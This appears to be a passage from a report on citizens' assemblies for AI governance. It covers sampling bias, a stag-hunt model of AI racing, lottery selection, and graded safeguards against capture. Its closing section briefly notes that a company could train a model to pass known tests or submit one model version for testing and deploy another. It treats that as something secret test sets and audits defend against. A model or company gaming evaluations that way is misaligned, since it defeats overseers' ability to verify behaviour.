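The best argument for the plan is that the world would at least have the first draft if time runs out. Landemore would prefer a slower process that begins with people meeting in person, but she doubts there is time for one.

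The first tier has an obvious eligibility filter, because it consults only users. A billion users is about one person in eight. If 70 per cent of users wanted AI development to go faster, but only 40 per cent of everyone else did, a consultation of users would report a large majority for speed, although only about 44 per cent of the world's people would support it. Users of AI products probably like them more than non-users do, so the bias would tend to favour the companies even if nobody intended it.

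Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, but she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. The comparison shows that a flawed text can improve, but also that the people it excludes may have to wait a long time. That is a problem for a plan based on having very little time.

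She also reports that *The Economist* compared the values of 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies, and they tended to express a narrower range of moral views than people around the world hold. If such a model merged a billion answers, the draft could lean toward the model's own values. Landemore suggests having several models debate, because their disagreements might leave a record for others to check. This would help correct for one model's quirks, but not for a slant that all the models share.

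The draft would then set the agenda for the later tiers. A global assembly could reject it in principle, but its 100 members would find it hard to start over after receiving a text endorsed by hundreds of millions of people. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that a process started by technology companies "does not end as one owned by them", but the UN would enter only at the end, after the companies' models had written the first version.

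### Pacing as a stag hunt

A month later, Landemore and Tang called for an independent global assembly on the pace of AI, in response to statements from inside the AI industry. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, similar to an employee's. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

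Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use that larger race as their main argument against binding rules at home.

They compare both races to a stag hunt, a story that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only out of fear that somebody else will.

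Some invented numbers make the argument precise. They show what a company gains, depending on what its rival does:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company believes its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds, so a company with enough confidence in its rival has reason to slow down even without a world government to force it.

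The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will hold back. Suppose there are five, the plan fails if any one races, and each company thinks every rival is 90 per cent likely to hold back. The chance that all four rivals do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, which is just below the threshold, so all five would race. If each company thought every rival was 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance would be 81 per cent and all five would slow down.

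Landemore and Tang want that confidence to come from verification and from a witness whom all sides believe. The promised evaluators could provide some of the verification. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a company's rivals, let alone a rival government, if the company engages them and defines the risk thresholds they use. The global assembly is meant to have the credibility that those evaluators lack.

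### Whether the rivals want the stag

The argument depends on the 3 in the bottom row of the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead, the company would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and more confidence in the rival wouldn't help, because the company would only conclude that it could win by racing.

Public statements by the US government fit the second version at least as well. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that puts a high value on racing alone. But politicians bluff, and a government privately open to a joint slowdown might say the same thing before a negotiation.

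In *AI 滅世在即？* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Tang also says that under purely voluntary commitments, whoever stops first is overtaken by rivals who made no commitment. Tang compares this with the hole in the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controlled the chemicals responsible. The comparison supports international rules more than it supports an assembly, because governments negotiated that treaty without one.

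The type of game also affects the temptation to corrupt the witness. In the stag hunt, a company that fooled everyone and raced in secret would get 3 instead of 4, so it would have no reason to try. In the prisoner's dilemma it would get 5, and capturing a trusted witness would be worth a lot of money. An assembly would therefore be safest if Landemore and Tang are right about what the rivals want. If they are wrong, Landa and Pevnick's worry about trusted bodies would apply to the assembly.

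Ordinary people may also be unable to act as witnesses to anything so technical. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies suit questions about values and acceptable risk. It advises against asking them to diagnose technical incidents, partly because members would need specialised knowledge and partly because sharing the details could be dangerous. Checking whether a company is secretly training a stronger model is closer to diagnosis. Members could decide how much risk is acceptable, but they would rely on inspectors to learn whether a company was exceeding it, so whoever appointed the inspectors would control the evidence.

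### How a world lottery would work

No register lists everyone in the world, so organisers would have to find another way to draw names. The best-known example is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met in 2021. Its organisers chose 100 places on the map by lottery, weighted towards densely populated areas. Local organisations near each place then found people willing to take part, often by approaching them in person, and a second lottery picked 100 members from these candidates. According to Davies, a successor brought together 100 people chosen by lottery for an assembly linked to COP30, the 2025 climate summit in Brazil.

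The search for candidates is harder to check than the draw of places. Suppose half the people in every area favour slowing AI down, but a local host who wants that result finds mostly sympathetic candidates, so that the chosen member has an 80 per cent chance of favouring it. If 20 of the 100 hosts did this, supporters would gain six seats on average. If all 100 did it, following one partner organisation's lead, supporters would gain 30. The hosts' judgement would matter in much the same way as the Florentine scrutiny, although many more people would be involved in making it.

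A global assembly on AI would have to be credible to the US and Chinese governments in particular, a problem that an assembly on climate can more easily avoid. In an assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population, India would have about 18 members, China about 17 and the United States about four. If members were drawn without quotas, about 14 draws in 1,000 would include no Americans. The US government seems very unlikely to accept such a body's judgment on what American companies may build. Organisers could give China and the United States 17 seats each, but an American would then be about four times as likely as a Chinese person to get a seat.

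Organisers would also need permission to work inside China. Washington wouldn't trust members chosen from names the Chinese government supplied, and Beijing might not trust members found by a foreign charity. Members would go home afterwards, and a government could put pressure on them or their families while the assembly was still meeting. If recommendations needed 80 per cent support, 21 votes could block one, so a government that controlled 17 members would need only four allies. The same applies to any large country that could influence its own members, including India.

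### Who would pay, brief and translate

AI companies and the governments leading the AI race have money to fund public deliberations and an interest in the answer. Many of the richest donors in this field made their fortunes in technology or have strong views about AI risk, so philanthropic foundations may be less neutral than they look. Several funders with opposing interests would be better than one, although each could still threaten to withdraw its money.

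A faction would probably gain more from controlling the briefing than from controlling the draw. The post *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* predicts that AI safety wouldn't come up as a concern in most assemblies outside a few countries. It describes an imaginary world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that concluded air pollution was urgent and climate change was a problem for later, which people might then have cited for decades.

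This worry is fair, but the person raising it already has a view of what members should worry about. A briefing that opened with the risk of human extinction would push members toward a slowdown, and one that opened with cheaper medical care would push them the other way, though both could be accurate. The New Haven experiment suggests that deliberation changes opinions more on unfamiliar subjects, and few subjects would be less familiar to many members of a world assembly than the training of frontier models.

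The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI spent three months on a report for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The UN General Assembly appoints these experts, so a lottery-selected assembly that relied on them wouldn't be fully independent of governments.

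Polls suggest that a panel's result would depend heavily on its briefing. Hendrix compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. If panels of 40 were drawn at random from a public with that level of support, fewer than one in ten would start with the 30 votes needed for a 75 per cent majority. In most of the others, supporters of a pause would still have to win members over, so both sides would have a reason to fight over the choice of speakers. These polls don't measure opinion in China, India or Nigeria. Frazier, who interviewed Tang about assemblies in October 2026, notes that although demand for regulation has surged in the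 United States, people haven't settled what kind they want or who should provide it.

Translation would add another person between the briefing and the member. Tang's Chinese post describes "pacing" the frontier as 配速, a runner's term for managing speed that doesn't necessarily mean slowing down. If an interpreter chose a word closer to "halt", members would hear a different proposal, and most people in the room wouldn't notice. In the 2021 assembly, local hosts often helped with both recruitment and interpretation, so the person who recruited a member could also be explaining the evidence to them. Recordings would let others check the translation later, but a member who speaks only one language couldn't check it during the discussion.

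### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

A coalition is already trying to connect public deliberation to the UN's talks through what it calls a citizens' track. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of these talks to create "docking points", fixed places where they would have to hear and consider the results of deliberations. In the consultation response, Davies gives examples such as input to the agenda before each meeting and slots on the main programme, and also calls for a standing mechanism to track how public input shaped the talks.

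The campaign is at an early stage. It held its first workshop with the Swiss foreign ministry and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes a global citizens' assembly, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the campaign was still drafting partnership agreements and raising money. It ran sessions in Geneva during the July meetings and is now preparing for the 2027 Dialogue and an AI summit Switzerland will host that year.

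Its plans cover several kinds of event, which would be open to capture in different ways. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which differ in recruitment and preparation. A global coalition also plans deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. If thousands of local conversations fed into one report, a faction would gain little by steering any one of them and more by influencing whoever wrote the report or the shared discussion guide.

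The earlier *OpenGovHub discussion* (Connected by Data, 2024) included among its options a group of experts with money to commission deliberations on AI from existing assemblies. This could save a great deal of time, because a standing climate assembly could consider AI's environmental effects without a new draw. The group would also decide which subjects the public considered.

Davies's claim that participation "increases resilience to capture" is too general, because an open consultation is easy to flood and Ostbelgien's council came to depend on its staff. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, names Connected by Data as its interim secretariat and lists among its supporters several organisations that run or promote assemblies. They would gain work and influence if the UN adopted the idea, though they probably know more than anyone about how to do it. So far, the track makes no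 decisions that a faction could capture.

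## Safeguards and how well each has been tested

Researchers know much more about how to steer an assembly than about how to prevent this. The table grades the main safeguards by the evidence for them. "Tested by experiment" means researchers used the safeguard under controlled conditions and recorded what it revealed. "Seen in practice" means a real assembly or similar event has used the safeguard. "Only argued for" covers proposals without a documented trial in an assembly.

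| Route | Safeguard | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Quotas | Seen in practice | Unequal chances for volunteers |
| Eligibility | Invitation list that auditors can check | Only argued for | Extra work and some risk to privacy |
| Eligibility | Checks on volunteers' answers | Only argued for | Paperwork that deters some people |
| Eligibility | Public lottery over whole panels | Seen in practice | A public event |
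| Eligibility | Rules against AI company staff and investors | Only argued for | Loss of some informed people |
| Agenda | Question from an independent or lottery-chosen body | Seen in practice | A second body to pay and support |
| Agenda | Members' right to widen the remit | Seen in practice | Less time for each topic |
| Briefing | Experts nominated by opposing sides | Seen in practice | Fringe views can look like half the debate |
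| Briefing | Members' right to call witnesses | Seen in practice | Late bookings and longer meetings |
| Briefing | Published materials | Seen in practice | Lobbyists can prepare too |
| Moderation | Random assignment of moderators | Tested by experiment | Almost none |
| Moderation | Rotation | Seen in practice | Moderators know their groups less well |
| Moderation | Recordings | Seen in practice | Members may speak less freely |
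| Moderation | Parallel groups with different moderators | Tested by experiment | Hundreds of extra participants |
| Uptake | Commitments made in advance | Seen in practice | Less freedom for the commissioner |
| Uptake | Reasoned reply to each recommendation | Seen in practice | Officials' time |
| Uptake | Later review by members | Seen in practice | More work for tired volunteers |

Random assignment and parallel groups received the top grade for detecting a moderator's influence, not for preventing it. None of the experiments tested a safeguard against an organiser who was trying to get round it.

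### Eligibility

In 2017 and 2018 a recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly filled seven places from his personal contacts instead of following the procedure. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) reports that activists who opposed the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased, which they could do without showing that the seven had changed any votes.

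Organisers can't publish the names and addresses of everyone they invite, but they can make later changes to the list detectable by publishing a hash of it before anyone replies. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the list, and it would change if somebody altered even one address. The organisers also publish the number of invitations in each area. An auditor with access to the list can later check that it matches the hash and includes every panel member. This check would probably have exposed the Irish recruits.

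A locked list also makes it possible to prove that a draw was random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method for auditing private data, such as secret AI test questions. The data holder registers a locked list with several independent servers. A public network that emits a new random number every three seconds then picks the sample, using a number generated after the list was locked. An assembly could choose addresses from a population register in the same way.

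The main way to cheat a verifiable draw is to repeat it in secret and announce only the best result. If a fair draw favours a faction half the time, an organiser who draws five times can satisfy the faction about 97 times in 100. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having a name agreed for each draw in advance. An honest server accepts only one list under that name, and auditors ask the servers directly whether the organiser has abandoned an earlier draw. But the method proves only that the sample came fairly from the locked list, so it would not have caught the Medici, who controlled which names went into the bags.

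The second draw, from the pool to the panel, is harder to show in public because of the quotas. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, solve this with a lottery over complete panels:

1. Software works out how likely each volunteer should be to get a seat.
2. It builds 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas and numbers them from 000 to 999. Some may be duplicates.
3. Organisers publish the panels with a code in place of each name. A volunteer who appears on 80 of them has an 8 per cent chance.
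4. At a public event, somebody draws three numbered balls, one for each digit. Balls 4, 0 and 7 would seat panel 407.

Organisers used this method in Michigan in 2020. On 11 real pools, it kept volunteers' chances of selection almost exactly as the software had set them. Baharav and Flanigan found that it also works with Goldilocks, the algorithm that limits the gain from lying, and makes the highest and lowest chances little or no worse.

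Whoever builds the 1,000 panels can still rig them. Suppose a pool of 80 people contains 40 supporters of a proposal and 40 opponents, and the panel has 40 seats. A dishonest organiser who knows their views builds 900 panels with 22 supporters each and 100 panels with only two. Every volunteer appears on exactly 500 panels and so has a 50 per cent chance of being selected, but supporters have a 90 per cent chance of holding a majority. The published list wouldn't reveal the rigging, because it doesn't record anyone's opinion of the proposal.

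Generating each panel independently at random would prevent this. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that picking one panel from such a list is equivalent to a single random draw. With 10,000 panels and a pool of 1,000, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that everyone's published chance of selection is within 2.5 percentage points of the true one. A long list also makes it almost useless to rerun the software in secret, because the share of panels that favour a faction barely changes between lists. The public would still need proof that the software ran as promised, which a public random number could supply. No assembly seems to have combined independently generated panels with a public random number.

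Checks on volunteers' answers are more limited, because an organiser can compare an age or address with a document but can't check a person's attitude to AI this way. Asking for paperwork may also put off people with insecure housing or little trust in officials, whom the quotas are meant to include.

Rules on conflicts of interest would rarely affect the panel. If an AI company has 5,000 employees in a country of 250 million adults, 20,000 random invitations will reach, on average, fewer than one employee. The rules matter much more for people organisers choose by hand, such as experts, moderators and the oversight group. Investors are harder to define, because many people own technology shares through a pension fund without knowing it. A workable rule might exclude anyone who works for an AI company or owns its shares directly, and ask everyone else, including paid campaigners against the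 companies, to declare their interests. It would still miss a consultant who hopes for a contract next year.

### Agenda

Ostbelgien's council has shown that people chosen by lot can set an assembly's question, but also that a parliament can take back part of that power by changing the law.

Bogotá divided the work among successive assemblies. According to DemocracyNext, a first assembly of 110 people set broad objectives for the city's planning. A second, whose 60 members included 18 from the first, turned the objectives into recommendations. A third, whose 70 members included 25 from the second, reviewed the recommendations and added detail. The city still chose the general subject, but a faction trying to control the result would have had to influence several groups. The returning members are the weak point, because they know the earlier reasoning and newcomers may defer to them.

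A right to widen the remit is useful only if members have time to exercise it. French members added ecocide to a mandate on emissions, so a determined group can go beyond its question even without a formal right. Commissioners can respond by filling the timetable or by dismissing the new topic as out of scope. Organisers could reserve a session for topics requested by, say, a quarter of members, and the commissioner's duty to reply should cover those topics too. This right would make the assembly less predictable for the commissioner and leave members less time for the original question.

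### Briefing

The choice of experts can discredit an assembly before it meets. According to *Austria's Climate Citizen Council*, a critical post on Equality by Lot, Austria's climate ministry put two climate activists in charge of selecting the scientific experts for its assembly. The post's author also finds it suspicious that the only bid for the organising contract came from a consortium of three partners, two of which had offices near a Green business group's. Nearby offices are weak evidence of collusion, but putting activists in charge of the selection gave opponents a reasonable complaint, however good the experts were.

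One commenter on the post proposes copying the courts, where each side calls its own experts and nobody pretends they are impartial. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a partial precedent. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that the review convenes a small panel to study a ballot measure, hear from advocates and experts, and write a statement for voters. A ballot measure has a yes side and a no side, which makes it easier to divide the time fairly. The experiments in which opposing frames cancelled each other out also give the courtroom approach some indirect support.

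Most questions have more than two sides, so somebody has to decide which ones are heard. Another commenter warns that tobacco companies could have used an adversarial hearing to obscure the scientific consensus on cancer, but adds that members who hear no opposition risk false certainty. A company could also fund a mild critic to take one of the places reserved for its opponents. Letting several established critics choose their own experts, and giving each side the same budget to prepare, would make that tactic harder.

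Members could vote on the witnesses instead, but a simple vote may not produce balance. In the post's example, six jurors, four for a proposal and two against, have time to hear two witnesses. The four supporters split their votes evenly between two friendly witnesses, while the two opponents each vote for a different witness. The supporters' witnesses each win a place by two votes to one. Reserving one place for each side solves this problem when there are only two sides.

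A third suggestion is to have a separate lottery-selected body write the rules for choosing witnesses before it knows which subjects will come up, so it couldn't favour a side. Critics reply that the task is too complex for such a body and that nobody can plan for unknown subjects. No assembly seems to have tried this.

French members had some of their requests for speakers refused or ignored, so a right to call witnesses needs time and money set aside for it. The right also can't help members who don't know that an expert exists. If the organiser published the briefing two weeks before the first meeting, along with who nominated and paid each speaker, outsiders could point out omissions in time for them to be corrected. An organiser could defeat this by publishing 1,000 pages at once, or by letting members get most of their information from private conversations with a chatbot.

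### Moderation

Assigning moderators to tables by lot just before each session would stop a faction from placing a friendly moderator where it needed votes. It would also let researchers measure differences between moderators, as they did in São Tomé. It would not protect against a commissioner that hired only moderators who share its views.

Rotation limits how long a biased moderator can influence the same people, but it also lets that moderator reach everyone. It seems most useful when members can compare their experiences and complain. The researchers in Tanzania reshuffled groups halfway through but didn't compare them with groups that stayed together, so the effect of rotation is unknown.

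Recordings help only if somebody reviews them. Five tables that meet for six hours a day produce 120 hours of talk in four days. If a moderator steered ten of those hours, a reviewer who listened to 12 hours chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of hearing at least one of the ten, but might not recognise the steering. Transcripts helped Parisi and colleagues work out how an AI moderator had shifted money between charities, but they had a reason to look because they already knew from the results that something had changed.

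The strongest test of an AI moderator is to compare parallel groups, some run by the AI and some by human moderators, but a panel of 40 is too small for this. Organisers could run the test beforehand with several hundred other people, half of them in each kind of group. The result would apply to the assembly only if it used the same model with the same instructions. An independent body should keep a record of both, since a supplier could pass the test with one version and send the assembly another.

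### Uptake

Governments can easily promise to adopt an assembly's recommendations before anyone has read them. Macron promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter", but the promise was broken when the bill was drafted. A promise to reply to recommendations is more modest and easier to enforce. In Ireland, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), the relevant parliamentary committee considers an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, which may have to give reasons for those it rejects.

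No study has compared similar commissioners with and without a duty to reply. Commissioners that accept the duty may already have been more willing to act, so a high adoption rate among them wouldn't prove that the duty worked.

A company could avoid following a recommendation by accepting it in vaguer terms. For example, an assembly might recommend that a model "must tell users when it is unsure about medical facts", and the company might adopt "the model should be appropriately candid" and count this as acceptance. Printing the two sentences side by side, with a reason for every change and the name of the person responsible, would let readers judge whether the company had accepted the recommendation.

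Commitments should also cover the contractors' fee. One commissioner threatened to withhold the fee until the contractors changed the members' report. A commissioner can't withhold the money if it has already paid the full fee into an independent account.

Members can return later to judge what happened to their proposals, as they did in France and as Ostbelgien's council does continuously. They know what they meant, but they also have a stake in the proposals, and a new panel would be less attached to them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies could review whether institutions had acted legitimately by comparing their actions with accepted social norms. This is close to Bagg's oversight jury, and neither has been tested yet.

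### OECD principles and permanent assemblies

The OECD's eleven good-practice principles, published in 2020, combine many of these safeguards. They cover purpose, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness, representativeness, information, group deliberation, time, integrity, privacy and evaluation. Under integrity, for example, the OECD wants a team at arm's length from the commissioner to have the final say on the process. Under information, it wants members to be able to choose some of the speakers.

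The OECD derived the principles from existing assemblies and practitioners' advice, not from experiments, so they belong under "seen in practice". They call for a neutral question in plain language but don't specify who should write it, and they don't require anyone to test moderators for bias. DemocracyNext bases its guide on the same principles, and its founders developed the OECD's toolbox for deliberative democracy, so the guide's agreement with the principles isn't independent support for them.

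Making an assembly permanent can protect it from a government that would prefer not to convene one. Ostbelgien's parliament unanimously passed the law establishing its assembly, and the Paris assembly and Brussels's climate assembly also have a legal basis. Permanent assemblies typically replace their members every six months or every year, according to *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026). Regular replacement can improve representation over time. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population can expect 0.4 of a seat on one panel of 40, but two seats over five panels.

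The evidence on permanence is mixed and comes mainly from European case studies. A legal basis secures meetings and a budget, but it can't make officials take the advice seriously. The staff also remain while the members change. In Ostbelgien, that gave the secretariat influence over most of the process, even though separate bodies were supposed to check one another. Fixed terms for staff and an outside body to appoint them might help, but they would also mean losing experience.

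### An assembly on a model's published values

Suppose an AI company asks an assembly of 60 people to revise the document that sets out its model's values, such as Anthropic's constitution. For this assembly, the table combines the strongest safeguards against each route to capture, though nobody has tested them together.

| Route | Arrangement | What the company could still control |
|---|---|---|
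| Eligibility | A university locks the invitation list, sets quotas that include people who don't use AI, and draws one of 10,000 published panels in public | Which countries take part |
| Agenda | A separate group drawn by lot writes the question, and members can add demands on the company itself | Which models the document covers |
| Briefing | The company and its critics nominate equal numbers of experts with equal budgets, and members choose the rest | What its engineers reveal about training |
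| Moderation | Human moderators change tables by lot, and AI systems from two other suppliers write separate summaries for members to correct | Little, unless the suppliers share its interests |
| Uptake | The company pays in advance, answers every recommendation within 90 days, and faces a new jury after a year | How the text affects training, and whether another assembly meets |

Having two AI systems each write a summary adapts Landemore's suggestion that several models debate. If the summaries disagreed about whether members had asked for outside audits, the members would know to check that point.

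An assembly can easily overlook the company's control over which models its rules cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written for the company's mainline, general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. This may be reasonable, since a model for biomedical research needs different rules from a public chatbot. But a company could accept every recommendation for its public model and then move a profitable activity to a specialised one. The assembly should therefore ask for a list of all the company's models, and for a reason whenever the document doesn't apply to one.

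Control over training matters even more, because a company could adopt an assembly's wording in full but give it little weight in training, and nobody could tell from the document. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that the model's outputs might not always adhere to it. An assembly on values therefore has to follow both the wording and the model's behaviour.

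Members could write 200 test situations, such as a user asking for medical advice the model isn't sure about, and agree on what would count as a good answer. The university would keep the situations secret so that the company couldn't train the model to pass, and would run them on the model before and after the revision. The university should also hire the evaluators. Landemore and Tang object to evaluators whom AI companies engage and who apply the companies' own thresholds, and their objection is just as strong here.

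Tests can't cover everything users ask, so auditors would also want to see real conversations. The company could remove personal details, lock a set of 1,000 conversations and use a public random number to select 100 for inspection. By Karamuk and colleagues' formula, the sample would almost certainly include a violation if 50 of the 1,000 conversations broke the rules, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of doing so if only one did. The company would also decide which conversations went into the set.

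The company could also change the document after the jury had finished. Requiring it to publish every change, with a reason, would make this visible. Requiring it to call a new panel before any major change would do more, but a contract or a law would have to bind the company to this. Otherwise it could stop holding assemblies.
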